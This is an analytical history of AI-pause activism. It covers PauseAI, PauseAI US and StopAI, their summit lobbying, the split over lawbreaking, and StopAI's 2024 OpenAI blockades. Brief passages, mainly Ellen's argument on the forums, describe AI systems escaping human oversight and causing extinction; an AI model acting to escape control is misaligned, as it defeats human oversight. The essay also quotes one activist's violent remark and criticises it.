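| An international agency to approve large training runs and releases | Cooperation between national safety institutes on research and testing guidelines |
| No training beyond GPT-4 without a guarantee of safety | A voluntary promise by 16 companies to stop if they cannot keep risks below their own thresholds |
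| Safety ahead of economic growth | Safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals |

PauseAI's proposal would stop training until a developer can guarantee safety. The companies' promise in the Seoul commitments also sets a condition for pausing, but it reverses the burden of proof by letting training continue until a developer concludes that its own model is too dangerous. Each company chooses its thresholds, with outside advice, and judges whether a model has crossed them. It may later change its approach if it explains why, and it faces no penalty for breaking its promise. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said that regulation would obviously have to accompany it.

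A published promise at least gives campaigners something to hold a company to. PauseAI did this in June 2025, when it protested at Google DeepMind's London office and accused the company of breaking safety commitments.

There is no sign that the May protests affected any of these agreements. The British government described the company commitments as building on those from Bletchley and on earlier voluntary codes, and Anna Makanju of OpenAI likened them to a framework her company had adopted the previous year. Diplomats usually settle most of the wording of such statements before ministers arrive, so a protest eight days beforehand was probably too late to change much.

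The Future of Life Institute (2024) asked for far less than PauseAI on the day before the summit. It mainly recommended that the safety institutes formalise their cooperation and appoint a coordinator, as a step towards an international agency. The leaders went some way towards this in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). Governments were already moving in that direction, so the institute cannot claim much credit either. But it had asked for a step that ministers could take that week, while PauseAI had asked them to begin negotiating a worldwide ban.

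The ministers' statement also raises a problem for PauseAI's strategy. The group believed that politicians lacked information about the danger and had not absorbed it emotionally. It had proposed that delegates take several days of lessons on AI risk, including on neural networks and superintelligence. In Seoul, the ministers had an interim scientific report on AI safety to consult, and they acknowledged in writing the risk of models escaping human oversight, but they still committed to promoting AI innovation. They may have signed the statement without absorbing the danger emotionally, as PauseAI would argue, or they may have understood the risk and judged that the economic and strategic benefits of AI were worth it.

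PauseAI later gave more weight to that second possibility. The current version of its *Theory of Change* lists the race between companies and between countries as the first reason there is no pause. The group now concedes that politicians who understood the risks "might still not want to slow down AI development". It still sees a summit and a treaty as the solution. That is a reasonable answer to a race, but it requires protesters to persuade several rival governments at about the same time.

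The next summits were less promising. French officials told CSIS that safety would be only one of five topics at the Paris meeting in February 2025. PauseAI organised protests in 18 cities for that meeting, and PauseAI's *International Paris AI Summit Protest for AI Safety (Stockholm, Sweden)* again asked the delegates to be "the adults in the room". For the summit in India in February 2026, PauseAI asked supporters to sign a petition and email their policymakers. Later that year, three years after its first protests, PauseAI again tried to persuade one government to call a meeting when its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, called on Britain to convene a "pause treaty summit".

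## The founding of PauseAI US and the split over breaking the law

By the time of the May 2024 protests, PauseAI's American supporters had their own organisation, PauseAI US. Holly Elmore ran it and required its protests to be legal. Sam Kirchner, her partner in the February protest at OpenAI, and Guido Reichstadter, another PauseAI activist, wanted to use civil disobedience and founded StopAI the same year.

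### From one organiser to a charity

Elmore came to AI from animal welfare. She has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard, where she organised effective altruists for six years, and she later studied wild animal welfare at the think tank Rethink Priorities. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, an interview from early 2024, she said that polls published after the March 2023 open letter had changed her mind about strategy. People working on AI safety had assumed that the public would not understand the problem and that politicians would think them crazy. The polls showed strong support for regulation, so she expected the field to start campaigning. When few people did, she started herself. She recalled in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* that she had to quit her job to do it.

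At first Elmore raised money as an individual. In her GoFundMe appeal, *Organizing to pause the development of AI*, she proposed letter-writing parties and reminders to call senators, with demonstrations to follow once she had recruited enough supporters. About 25 people came to her first protest, outside Meta's San Francisco office, against the company's release of language models that anyone could download. PauseAI lists a San Francisco protest on 29 September 2023 as "not officially PauseAI". Journalists were much more interested in the Meta protest than in the one she ran that October about the Bletchley summit. She suspected they found a dispute with a company easier to follow than a message to governments meeting abroad, and this was one reason she chose OpenAI as her next target.

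Elmore registered PauseAI US in California on 24 January 2024, nineteen days before the OpenAI protest. PauseAI lists it as a nonprofit public benefit corporation, which has no shareholders and must serve a public purpose. The British branch had incorporated in December 2023. The international group, which PauseAI US grew out of, became a Dutch foundation only on 13 February 2024, according to PauseAI's *Legal information*.

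Michael Dickens, a donor, asked Elmore why he had to choose between two organisations when he would rather give to one. She replied on PauseAI US's fundraising page on Manifund, a website for charitable projects, that her organisation needed to be a separate legal entity because it lobbied and had to follow American lobbying law closely. She thought the international group should ideally help national organisations get started and leave most protests and lobbying to them.

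Elmore also thought PauseAI US was better run. The international group had no full-time employees, and Joep Meindertsma led it while running a company. He wanted to pay volunteers small stipends, while Elmore wanted to hire staff to direct them. She conceded that his group had the better website and the larger online community. She was asking for money when she made this comparison, and she admitted her bias. The Future of Life Institute later funded both organisations, as Elmore has confirmed.

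### Staff, money and lobbying in 2024

PauseAI US had three full-time employees by November 2024: Elmore; Felix De Simone, an organiser who had worked on state environmental campaigns; and Lee Green, whom Elmore had just hired to run operations. In a fundraising post on the Effective Altruism Forum, PauseAI US (2024) put its yearly costs at $260,000 for salaries, about $24,000 for operations and at most $15,000 for events. Protests therefore accounted for no more than about 5 per cent of the budget, most of which paid for staff who could organise volunteers and talk to politicians.

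The post was an appeal for help, because the organisation had money only until the end of the year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a large donor to AI safety work, had given it several early grants but nothing in the main round. Elmore wrote in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election* that Open Philanthropy, the main funder in the field, would not support the organisation "for political reasons". PauseAI US asked for $150,000 to last until mid-2025 and raised about $100,000. One supporter, Greg Colbourn, gave $90,000. Elmore had already given up part of her salary. If the money ran out, she planned to keep the organisation running by herself, taking only what she needed to live in the Bay Area.

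Until it obtained its own charitable status, PauseAI US received tax-deductible donations through Manifund, which took 5 per cent of PauseAI US's income in return. American charities may spend only a limited share of their money on lobbying, roughly 20 per cent for PauseAI US. Elmore had therefore applied to set up a sister organisation, the PauseAI US Action Fund, which could raise money for lobbying without that limit.

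De Simone moved to Washington in August 2024 and by November had spoken to 16 Congressional offices, equivalent to about 3 per cent of Congress's 535 voting members. He approached both parties and concentrated on members of committees that deal with technology. He reported that many offices had never heard the argument that people might lose control of advanced AI. He compared a pause to the regulation of aviation and nuclear power, and called it "pro-safe innovation" so that it would not sound anti-technology. He also explained how governments could verify a treaty, for example by tracking chips. Some offices were more receptive than he had expected, and a few were even open to a pause. He planned to speak to more than 50 further offices in the next six months.

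In online workshops, De Simone helped volunteers write to legislators. Some volunteers emailed and called California's lawmakers during hearings on SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. PauseAI US also worked with representatives of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, whose members were mainly worried about digital copies of themselves. PauseAI US was developing a ballot measure with Gabriel Weil that would make AI developers pay for harm they caused even if nobody could prove they had been careless. It called its legal projects speculative.

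Another commenter on the fundraising post asked why PauseAI US should lobby at all when more experienced groups already did. Elmore replied that those groups relied on prestige or money, while hers relied on grassroots support and could ask for more. A demand for a full pause would make the other groups' more modest proposals look reasonable, which is the radical flank effect with PauseAI US as the radical group. By then, however, StopAI was already asking for more than PauseAI US.

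### How PauseAI US controls a protest

PauseAI US described its rules most fully in a statement in November 2025, after WIRED reported the alleged threat to OpenAI's staff. The organisation had a strong incentive then to describe itself as strict, and some of the rules may be newer than the 2024 protests.

The checks start before a protest. Elmore told Goldman that her organisation vets volunteers and tightly controls its message so that nobody associates it with extreme views. The international group, PauseAI, also has someone from its onboarding team invite each new volunteer to a one-to-one call. These conversations give organisers a chance to notice anyone who is attracted to violence or wants a different kind of campaign, but they cannot screen people who never volunteer, such as those who only post on the group's public chat server.

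American volunteers must also sign an agreement to remain nonviolent and obey the law. The agreement gives organisers clear grounds for expelling anyone who breaks it, and evidence that they did not approve of the conduct. The international group's code of conduct goes further and rules out verbal aggression. PauseAI tells protesters that violence is "the quickest way to undermine our message".

Organisers then consult the authorities and any security staff at the site, so that police and guards know what to expect. They check every sign and sometimes reject one. They do not allow words or images, such as blood, that could suggest violence even by accident. A photograph of a single sign may be all that most people see of a protest. *Organizing a protest*, from the international group PauseAI, is more concerned with publicity. It recommends thick markers and simple wording, and advises against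 swearing because the media often will not publish swear words.

PauseAI US wanted to deliver "a moral message, never a threat", so it also bars exaggerated or figurative language that someone could take as threatening. A protester may say that OpenAI's work could kill everybody, but may not use a metaphor that an employee leaving the building might hear as a promise of violence.

During the protest, one volunteer keeps the others from obstructing the pavement. Obstruction could give the police a reason to break up a lawful demonstration, and a crowd that spreads across a doorway is blockading it, even if unintentionally. At a protest the size of the one in San Francisco in May 2024, this job occupies one of about a dozen people.

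Elmore was more relaxed about signs in early 2024. Before the February protest, she told The Inside View that people could bring their own and "put whatever they want on them". But Samin asked her to approve his sign the day before the protest, so she was evidently checking some signs by then.

### Two accounts of the split

WIRED's report on the May 2024 protests described PauseAI's members as divided over what to do next, with some considering disruptive tactics. Elmore and StopAI's founders agree about what caused the disagreement but have since given different accounts of how it ended.

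Elmore told Goldman in 2026 that she had "kicked them out", referring to StopAI's founders, Kirchner and Reichstadter. In its November 2025 statement, PauseAI US said that its leaders had refused to let the two men take illegal action, such as chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors and preventing people from leaving. It said that StopAI existed because of that refusal and that the two organisations had never worked together. If the example is accurate, Kirchner and Reichstadter were already thinking about a blockade of OpenAI while they were in PauseAI. Elmore gave her account after Kirchner's alleged threats and a later attack on Sam Altman's home, when she had strong reason to stress the expulsion.

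Reichstadter described the founding as a meeting of minds. Morgan (2026), who spoke to him for *Inside the AI resistance*, reported that Reichstadter met Kirchner through PauseAI and that they bonded over civil resistance, which PauseAI did not allow. Reichstadter came to San Francisco in 2024, and he and Kirchner formed a new group. Morgan's article does not mention an expulsion.

PauseAI's ban excluded the methods Reichstadter knew best. In 2022 he went on hunger strike for two weeks outside the offices of the mayor of Miami-Dade County to protest about climate change. Two months later he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest the Supreme Court's abortion ruling, and told his followers in a video that "civil resistance works". He had worried about very powerful AI since college, and the release of ChatGPT made the danger seem much closer. In *Day 16 Hunger Strike*, an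 interview during his later fast outside Anthropic, he cited the American civil rights movement as evidence that such methods can change a whole country's opinion and laws.

In a 2024 StopAI press release, which WIRED later quoted, Kirchner said that PauseAI might look radical to "AI people and techies" but not to the general public, and that a complete stop to AGI did not look radical to the public either. The polls gave some support to his claim about PauseAI, since most Americans said they favoured a pause, but they did not show that the public would support people who chained doors shut to get one.

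The founders also cited a difference in goals. Reichstadter said StopAI's core principle was that superintelligence is too dangerous ever to build, whereas PauseAI would accept it once developers could make it safe. In the Consistently Candid podcast episode *Should we be engaging in civil disobedience to protest AGI development?*, he, Kirchner and a third founder, Remmelt Ellen, explained why they wanted a stop and not just a pause. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* traces StopAI to "No AGI", a social media hashtag and the name Kirchner used at the February protest.

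This disagreement probably mattered less than the one over tactics. Elmore wanted an indefinite pause, and said that if fifty years of research had not made AI safe, the case for stopping altogether would be clearer. When the writer Scott Alexander sorted people by their views on a pause, she asked him to put her under "stop". PauseAI US also welcomed supporters with very different reasons for wanting a pause, including artists, climate activists and people who did not want AI to take away human control over life. An organisation can include members who disagree about what should happen decades into a pause much more easily than members who plan to get arrested next month, because the public will hold everyone in it responsible for the lawbreaking.

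The split must have happened between the February protest, when Elmore and Kirchner were still working together, and StopAI's first blockades later in 2024. The two accounts are compatible, since Reichstadter and Kirchner could have decided to form their own group at about the time Elmore told them to leave.

### The case for lawful protest only

Before the split, Elmore explained her rule in her interview with The Inside View. She wanted "no disruptions" at PauseAI's protests, although she did not think disruption was always bad. PauseAI was among the first groups to protest about AI, and she wanted its conduct to be "unimpeachable".

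Her organisation's lobbying is a strong practical reason for the rule. De Simone was introducing Congressional staff from both parties to an unfamiliar danger and asking them to consider a drastic remedy. An aide risks little by meeting a group that has always obeyed the law, but might have to explain a meeting with one whose members were awaiting trial for blockading a company.

A lawful protest is also easier to join. Elmore wanted people to be able to turn up without a briefing, hold a sign they had made at a party and go for drinks afterwards. She hoped to attract older people and Republicans as well as technology workers. Many of them would not risk arrest, and a conviction could be disastrous for some, such as foreigners on visas. An organisation that relies on civil disobedience can offer such people supporting roles, but it cannot grow just by inviting everyone to do what its most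 committed members do.

Elmore also doubted that she could control the publicity from a stunt. She thought a group needed great skill to use public outrage well, and she was still learning to run ordinary protests. The February protest had already shown that a small event can easily lose part of its message. Arrests would give reporters a dramatic subject to write about instead of the reasons for a pause.

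Breaking the law was also a financial risk for PauseAI US, which had three employees and was raising money a few months at a time. Lawyers' fees or a lawsuit from OpenAI could have used up most of its reserves. It was also applying for charitable status, which the US tax authorities can refuse to an organisation that plans illegal acts. Elmore did not mention these risks in the interview, but anyone running a new charity would have had to consider them.

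Her argument left room for a group like StopAI. She told The Inside View that she could imagine an organisation "further than Pause AI" that did stunts, and pointed to PETA, an animal rights group known for provocative publicity. When she told people she was vegetarian, some replied that this was fine as long as she was not like PETA. She believed these people had gradually changed their views about the treatment of animals without noticing. This was her impression, and other things may have changed their minds.

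On this theory, Elmore needed to keep her distance from StopAI even if its blockades were useful. PETA could make other vegetarians look moderate only because people could tell them apart. If PauseAI had shared organisers with StopAI, it would have shared the blame for the blockades. The separation did not fully work. Transformer published its guide in November 2025 partly because the groups looked alike to outsiders, and Goldman still had to explain the difference five months later.

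The strongest reply to Elmore is that companies and governments can easily ignore a lawful protest by twenty people. OpenAI's employees could walk past the dozen protesters in May 2024, and the company did not answer KQED's request for comment. Elmore had already admitted that she had "reached a plateau in numbers". Her October 2023 protest had drawn less press interest than the Meta protest, perhaps because such protests were no longer new. If turnout does not grow and journalists lose interest, a group that rejects disruption has few ways to get attention.

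Elmore answered that everything she had organised had started small and grown. The San Francisco turnouts up to May 2024 did not support this. She also thought a few people could affect OpenAI by making it embarrassing to work there, and that even one person who stood outside for long enough might discourage recruits. Her interviewer thought this might only make employees angry.

Lobbying gave her a better answer, because an office can listen to a visitor without seeing a crowd. But she had said that her lobbying drew its authority from grassroots support, and a few dozen protesters are weak evidence of that. De Simone could cite the polls, but so could any other AI safety lobbyist. PauseAI US needed many more volunteers to write to their own representatives, and its strategy depended on recruiting them through lawful protest. The objection therefore identifies a serious weakness in that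 strategy, but it does not show that a dozen people blocking a door would achieve more.

### The objection to any public protest

Some critics within AI safety thought any public confrontation with the laboratories was a mistake, even if it was legal. Elmore said that people from other organisations had privately told her she was putting their work at risk, because they needed good relations with the companies. Some of them did not oppose a pause but wanted her to wait for a "warning shot", an accident serious enough to alarm the public without being a catastrophe. They expected popular pressure to come easily after that.

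She replied that mass movements look spontaneous but usually rely on a network that somebody has already built and that is ready to act. She added that there might be no warning shot, because the first serious accident could be the last. She also thought close relations with the companies were part of the problem. People who saw safety researchers working for AI companies, or going to parties with their staff, would in her view reasonably doubt that those researchers believed the technology could kill everyone.

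The risk of protesting depends on how much safety researchers achieve inside the laboratories. Elmore thought they achieved little and mostly helped companies build and test more capable models, so losing their access would not matter much. Someone who believes this testing could prevent a disaster has good reason to worry about upsetting the companies. Any damage would also be hard to detect, because a laboratory could become less helpful after a protest without saying why.

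The argument continued on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Elmore accused effective altruists of a "serious courage problem" and said many cared more about belonging to a technological elite than about what happened to the world. A former OpenAI employee agreed that social and financial pressure had made it hard to speak openly there. Another commenter was unsure that a pause should come so early, arguing that society might get only one chance at a pause and that it would be more valuable once AI was speeding up its own development. The commenter added that asking too soon could alienate people who would have supported a pause later.

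Elmore answered that campaigners who want a pause at any time have to start asking now, because public support takes time to build. That is a good reason to campaign early, but not to pause early. Her argument for pausing early, which she had made to The Inside View, was that nobody knows how close the danger is, so nobody can plan to stop just before reaching it.

A commenter in *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?* thought protests made the cause look "ridiculous" to onlookers who knew little about it. Elmore told The Inside View that many people in technology found protesting embarrassing, and that she did not mind if they stayed away.

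She blamed the same attitudes for her difficulty in raising money, writing that funders had rejected her applications because they disliked protests. Some commenters on her fundraising post suspected a conflict of interest, because Jaan Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, had invested in DeepMind and Anthropic. Another replied that Tallinn generally did not vote on the fund's grants. Neither comment shows why the fund turned PauseAI US down. In November 2026, *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026) still described grassroots groups as badly underfunded compared with the rest of AI safety.

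Elmore's criticism of individuals contributed to a break with the international group as well. The group announced this in a 2026 LessWrong post, *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*. It said that attacks on people's character were incompatible with its commitment to nonviolence, and that it would not win by "vilifying the people we're trying to bring to the table". PauseAI US had strict rules against anything that sounded like a threat, but the international group now objected to moral condemnation too. Several commenters thought it absurd to treat criticism of someone's character as a kind of violence. Others thought the group was right to leave, whatever reasons it gave. One suspected that it was trying to placate funders whom PauseAI US had angered. That year, da Rui and Fournes appealed for support in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building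 it*, and told readers at the start that they were not writing about PauseAI US.

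## StopAI's blockades of OpenAI in late 2024

Holly Elmore says she expelled Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter from PauseAI because they wanted to break the law. In September and October 2024 they blocked a road and then, twice, an entrance at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, the kind of action she had forbidden. Their new group, StopAI, argued that a few people could stop the development of AGI by doing this often enough.

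### Founders, members and demands

Kirchner, then in his mid-twenties, had moved from Seattle to start the group. KQED described him as a former electrical engineering technician and neuroscience student. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and a critic of both PauseAI and StopAI, added in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* that Kirchner had worked as a delivery driver and spent four months in a homeless shelter. Reichstadter was in his forties, had a degree in physics and mathematics, and had worked as a jeweller for 20 years. He left two teenage children in Miami to join the campaign, and told KQED he did so to guarantee them a future.

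StopAI (2025) named Derek Allen as a third co-founder in a July 2025 press release, but Goldman and Transformer credit only Kirchner and Reichstadter with founding the group. StopAI did not name Allen among the defendants for the 2024 blockades, though police detained him at another blockade in February 2025.

Reichstadter had already used civil disobedience in 2022, when he protested the Supreme Court's abortion ruling by spending 28 hours on a Washington bridge and, separately, by chaining himself to a security fence. According to news coverage quoted by Techdirt, he hoped the bridge climb would inspire civil disobedience across the country. StopAI similarly described its blockades as a signal to worried members of the public that they could act too.

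StopAI was tiny, and KQED reported that most of its members had once shared a house in West Oakland. The Register, a technology news site, reported that it had four full-time members and about 15 part-time volunteers, figures that probably came from StopAI itself. StopAI was not a formal non-profit, so unlike PauseAI US it had no charitable status to lose by breaking the law. Wynd Kaufmyn, an important recruit who taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years, told Morgan that she met Kirchner and Reichstadter at a pro-Palestinian demonstration and then started going to StopAI's meetings.

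StopAI wanted governments to ban AGI permanently and shut down every project working towards it, including OpenAI. It argued that nobody can have experimental evidence that an AI smarter than all of humanity will stay safe forever, so nobody should build one. On this view, developers could never meet PauseAI's condition for ending a pause.

In a longer proposal, StopAI gave mass job loss as another reason for the ban. The group has since deleted one version, which would have banned neural networks, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, above 10^25 FLOPS, presumably meaning the total arithmetic operations used in training. Anyone who broke the limit would have faced life in prison. StopAI's first website had put the danger point a hundred times lower, at 10^23. Weiss-Blatt pointed out in late 2025 that developers had already trained tens of models above the higher figure.

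### The blockades of September and October

StopAI listed three blockades on an event page for the trial it expected in January 2025, and named Kirchner and Reichstadter as the defendants. On 12 September they blocked the road in front of OpenAI's office at 1515 3rd Street. On 24 September and again on 21 October, they blocked the entrance to another OpenAI office, at 575 Florida Street.

The group publicised the October blockade a week in advance. Remmelt Ellen (2024), an organiser, reproduced its press release with his own comments in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*. StopAI promised a peaceful sit-in at the Florida Street gate from noon. It expected the police to arrest the protesters, who would return to the gate after each release until a court held them in custody. At trial they would plead the necessity defence, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm.

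No local news report from the time appears to exist for any of the three blockades. No published court record appears to show how many people took part, how long they closed the road or the entrance, whether the police warned them first, or how many people the police arrested. StopAI's page lists only the dates, the places and the names of the two defendants.

In December 2025 KQED reported that Kirchner and Reichstadter were awaiting trial on trespassing and other misdemeanour charges over protests that began in 2024, and that they readily admitted preventing OpenAI from doing business. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ last year* (2026) mentioned that police had arrested several StopAI members since 2024, but did not separate that year's arrests from later ones. Ellen wrote on 15 October that "catch and release" was happening at the time, so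 police had probably arrested and released someone after at least one of the September blockades.

Weiss-Blatt wrote that the two men went on trial on 6 January 2025. StopAI had announced that date but expected a postponement. The trial was probably postponed, since Gazetteer SF described Kaufmyn, who was tried in 2026, as the first member to stand trial in San Francisco. Her trial concerned the chaining of OpenAI's doors in February 2025. No verdict on the 2024 blockades appears to be public.

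StopAI listed no further blockade that year, despite its promise to keep returning to the gate. The pending charges may have discouraged its members, or it may have had too few of them. On 10 January 2025 it held a protest, billed as a "LEGAL Protest", at a third OpenAI address, 1455 3rd Street, and assured supporters that it planned only to hold signs. Although StopAI was devoted to civil disobedience, it evidently found it useful to offer people a protest at which they would not be arrested. The event page shows 18 attendees, about as many as the group had members and volunteers.

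### How much work a blockade could stop

StopAI wrote in its October press release that "we could very easily stop" the development of AGI if a small group repeatedly barricaded AI companies' offices and data centres. Ellen thought a small group could be "a thorn in OpenAI's side" and draw public attention to the company's recklessness, but that stopping AI would then require many communities to work together to restrict the data, labour and hardware that companies use, and what they do with the results.

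Estimating the staff-hours lost to a blockade helps show whether the press release's claim is plausible. The estimate is the product of four numbers: how long the entrance stays closed, how many employees need to use it during that time, the share of them who have no other way in, and the share of their waiting time they would otherwise have spent working.

The numbers in the table are illustrative, because OpenAI's real figures and the lengths of the 2024 blockades are unknown. They are based on an office of 1,000 people who each work 40 hours a week, or 40,000 staff-hours a week.

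| Assumption | Minor disruption | Moderate disruption | Complete closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours the entrance stays closed | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Employees who need to use it in that time | 10% | 30% | 100% |
| Of those, share with no other entrance | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Share of waiting time lost, after remote work | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Staff-hours lost | about 6 | 150 | 8,000 |
| Share of the office's weekly work | 0.02% | 0.4% | 20% |

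The moderate case probably overstates StopAI's effect. Its October sit-in was due to start at noon, when most people who were coming in that day would already have been inside. Programmers and researchers can also do much of their work from home or a café. A complete closure would require the police to leave the protesters alone all day and the building to have only one entrance.

If StopAI managed the moderate disruption every working day for a year, the office would lose just under 2 per cent of its work and finish the year about a week behind. If four people sat at the gate each day and the police arrested them all, there would be 1,040 arrests, an average of about 55 for each of StopAI's 19 or so members and volunteers.

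Even delaying work at one office by a week would not delay AGI by a week. OpenAI had other offices in San Francisco, as StopAI's choice of targets shows, and a training run continues in a data centre whether or not anyone can get into an office. Competitors would also keep working and gain ground on a company that protesters had slowed down.

AI companies cannot train models without data centres, but a blockade at the gate would mainly obstruct technicians and deliveries, because engineers can operate the computers remotely. Ellen expected protesters at a data centre to be on private property, with security guards ready to act. A closure would therefore probably be shorter than one on a city pavement, and StopAI would need to repeat it at many sites.

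The calculation leaves out effects that are hard to count. OpenAI might have to pay for more guards, and employees who walk past protesters willing to go to jail might start to doubt their work. A few resignations among senior researchers could matter more than thousands of lost hours. Ellen also hoped that more protesters would join, and the calculation would not apply to a blockade by hundreds of people at many sites. But the press release claimed that a small group could do it easily, and nothing StopAI did in 2024 supports that.

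StopAI's next blockade suggests that its organisers cared more about publicity than about disrupting work. They chained OpenAI's doors on a Saturday, when the offices were closed, as KQED noted.

### Whether the blockades drew attention

A week before the October sit-in, Kirchner said on *For Humanity*, a podcast about the danger of extinction from AI, that he wanted to "get on the news". He also hoped to find a prosecutor who would charge OpenAI's executives with the attempted murder of eight billion people. He told the host that he did not care about having a criminal record, because it would not matter if everyone was going to die soon.

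The 2024 blockades do not seem to have got him on the news. About a dozen people protested lawfully outside OpenAI that May, and KQED covered them the same day. Those protesters had the advantage of demonstrations in other countries and an OpenAI product launch, so the comparison is not entirely fair to StopAI. But it shows that a blockade does not automatically get more coverage than a rally.

StopAI did reach some people through sympathetic media. John Sherman, the podcast's host, made a documentary with the group, *Near Midnight in Suicide City*, and released it on 5 December 2024. Techdirt reported that it had about 60,000 views before its removal from YouTube, many more than the number of people who could have walked past the Florida Street gate. But Elmore also appeared in the film, so its audience can't all be attributed to the blockades, and many viewers of a channel about AI risk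 were presumably worried about AI already.

In December 2025, Reichstadter told KQED that blocking OpenAI's doors between October and February had "gotten attention around the world" and was the reason Sam Altman received a subpoena to testify at the trial. He had a point about the subpoena, because without criminal charges there would have been no trial at which to demand Altman's testimony. The subpoena made national news when a member of the defence team served it on Altman on stage in November 2025. But that was more than a year after the first blockade, and the charges by then included the February 2025 action, which reporters had covered at the time. The autumn sit-ins attracted little publicity themselves, though they contributed to this later coverage.

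StopAI also needed the attention to be favourable. In a press release, it cited a September 2023 poll in which 63 per cent of Americans said regulators should actively prevent superintelligent AI, and argued that OpenAI was defying the will of the people. Ellen was more careful to distinguish opinion from salience. He expected that most Americans did not yet feel strongly about the issue, since answering a survey question takes little commitment, and he wanted StopAI to publicise more examples of OpenAI's conduct.

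Some of the group's language made people less likely to view it favourably. Reichstadter promoted the October blockade by writing of OpenAI, "These people want to see you dead." In September he had written that if people treated AGI developers with precaution proportional to the danger, many "would have a bullet put through their head". Ellen insisted that StopAI was non-violent and would refuse to work with any activist who had other plans, but Reichstadter's September remark still gave readers reason to wonder how firmly the group was committed to non-violence.

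### The reaction on the forums

Ellen posted the press release on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers already worried about AI. His post ended with a score of minus 13, while a comment criticising it reached 121. Most of the criticism in the comments concerned how StopAI had explained the blockade, and the scores do not show how many readers objected to the blockade itself.

The critic, who writes as titotal, objected mainly to the bold, red-highlighted statement that the probability of AGI causing human extinction was greater than 99 per cent. Titotal thought readers would notice little else and, if they checked what experts believed, would find that only a fringe agreed. Titotal also criticised the capital letters, exclamation marks and long, confusing paragraphs, and predicted that StopAI would look like a group of cranks and that nobody would read as far as its points about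 present-day harms. Ellen broadly agreed and said the advice would help with future texts.

Another reader, Oscar Sykes, found an error in StopAI's claim that AI experts put the chance of extinction from AGI at 14 to 30 per cent. He pointed out that the 14 per cent was an average of researchers' estimates for an "extremely bad" outcome, and that the median was 5 per cent. Ellen acknowledged the mistake. He had already warned in the post that the 30 per cent came from a small survey whose respondents were largely self-selected.

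The reasoning behind the 99 per cent figure was also weak. StopAI argued that human extinction was almost certain because nobody can prove that an AGI will never want something that leads to it. Ellen himself called this step "a reasoning leap". A lack of proof that something is safe does not make it almost certain to be dangerous, though it is a good reason for caution, which is all that the demand for a ban requires.

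He tried to fill the gap with a longer argument. AGI would run on hardware whose production and maintenance need conditions that can be lethal to people, such as extreme temperatures and certain chemicals. Its components would vary, and those better at getting themselves maintained and copied would become more common, much as in biological evolution. Over time the whole system would reshape the environment to suit its hardware. Ellen believed no control mechanism could detect and correct enough of these effects to prevent this, so extinction would follow eventually, whatever goals the designers had given the AGI.

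The main dispute is whether errors would accumulate faster than anyone could correct them. On LessWrong, where *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* also appeared, one commenter pointed to semiconductor factories, which are highly automated. Failures there do not build up until everyone at the factory is dead, because people and machines notice and fix them. Ellen needs to explain why this would stop working once AGI ran the factories. He cited theoretical limits to control, but a limit on perfect control does not show that adequate control is impossible.

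Some LessWrong readers went further and called the work behind his argument "crankery". Ellen objected that they were judging it by its style and by the opinions of well-known researchers instead of looking for a false premise or a faulty step. The objection was fair, but a group trying to persuade the general public can hardly expect people to study its proofs. A more sympathetic reader respected the group for acting but wished it would drop the figure, because even natural allies in PauseAI would have to say they disagreed with it.

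As titotal had pointed out, climate protesters gain credibility from a large body of scientific work. A commenter who used the name ClimateDoc doubted that expert opinion mattered so much, arguing that Extinction Rebellion, the British climate group, had attracted a large following while warning of human extinction, a claim without much scientific support. Others disputed whether climate groups based their case on human extinction. ClimateDoc was probably right that few people check an activist group's figures, but StopAI needed journalists and politicians' staff, who are more likely to check.

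Another reader, MaxRa, appreciated the group's commitment but thought the blockade came too soon. Most people and journalists saw no immediate danger from AI, MaxRa argued, so they would probably ridicule the protest. A blockade after a concrete harm would get more favourable coverage, in MaxRa's view, and the protesters could then turn the discussion to greater dangers. Ellen replied that StopAI should put more emphasis on harms already happening, including the use of personal and copyrighted data, job losses among creative workers, deepfakes and the environmental cost of computing. This might have made the protest easier to understand, as the Pentagon issue had in February, but people who objected to deepfakes would not necessarily want a permanent ban on AGI.

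One reader agreed with all of titotal's criticisms but still upvoted the post, because he was glad that some effective altruists had the conviction to oppose a company their own movement had helped grow. He did not expect the blockade to do much to stop AGI, but considered it a good small step.

### Legal objections and Ellen's replies

The most practical criticism came from a commenter, Jason, a former law clerk at an appeal court, who stressed that he had not looked up Californian law and was not giving legal advice. StopAI had written that winning with the necessity defence might let its members block AI offices "to our heart's content". Jason said this was unlikely because a jury's acquittal does not bind other courts. Binding precedents come from appeal courts, but prosecutors cannot appeal an acquittal and defendants generally cannot appeal a judgment in their favour. StopAI could therefore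 set a precedent only by losing at trial and then winning on appeal. An acquittal might still discourage prosecutors from bringing similar cases. Ellen said he had privately doubted that a victory would give the group a free pass every time.

The plan had another weakness. StopAI's own definition of the necessity defence required an emergency, but the group's organisers publicly defended the blockade with incompatible accounts of that emergency. Elsewhere in the discussion, a commenter put the probability of human extinction in the next ten years at less than one in a million, and Ellen agreed as far as AI was concerned. He expected the disaster to take much longer, and wanted the defendants to rely partly on harms that OpenAI was already causing. His colleagues thought the danger was far more urgent. Kaufmyn later told KQED that there was a credible risk of extinction within one to three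 years. Ellen was not a defendant, so his view need not have affected the case.

Jason also warned that OpenAI could sue the protesters for damages, whatever happened in the criminal courts. Ellen admitted that he had not considered this. He was unsure whether to treat it as a serious personal risk or as a great opportunity to present evidence against OpenAI in public, and noted that Kirchner had no money to pay damages. Having no money might have protected Kirchner, but it would not have reassured a volunteer with savings or a house. OpenAI could also have sought a court order keeping the protesters away, which would work just as well against people with no money.

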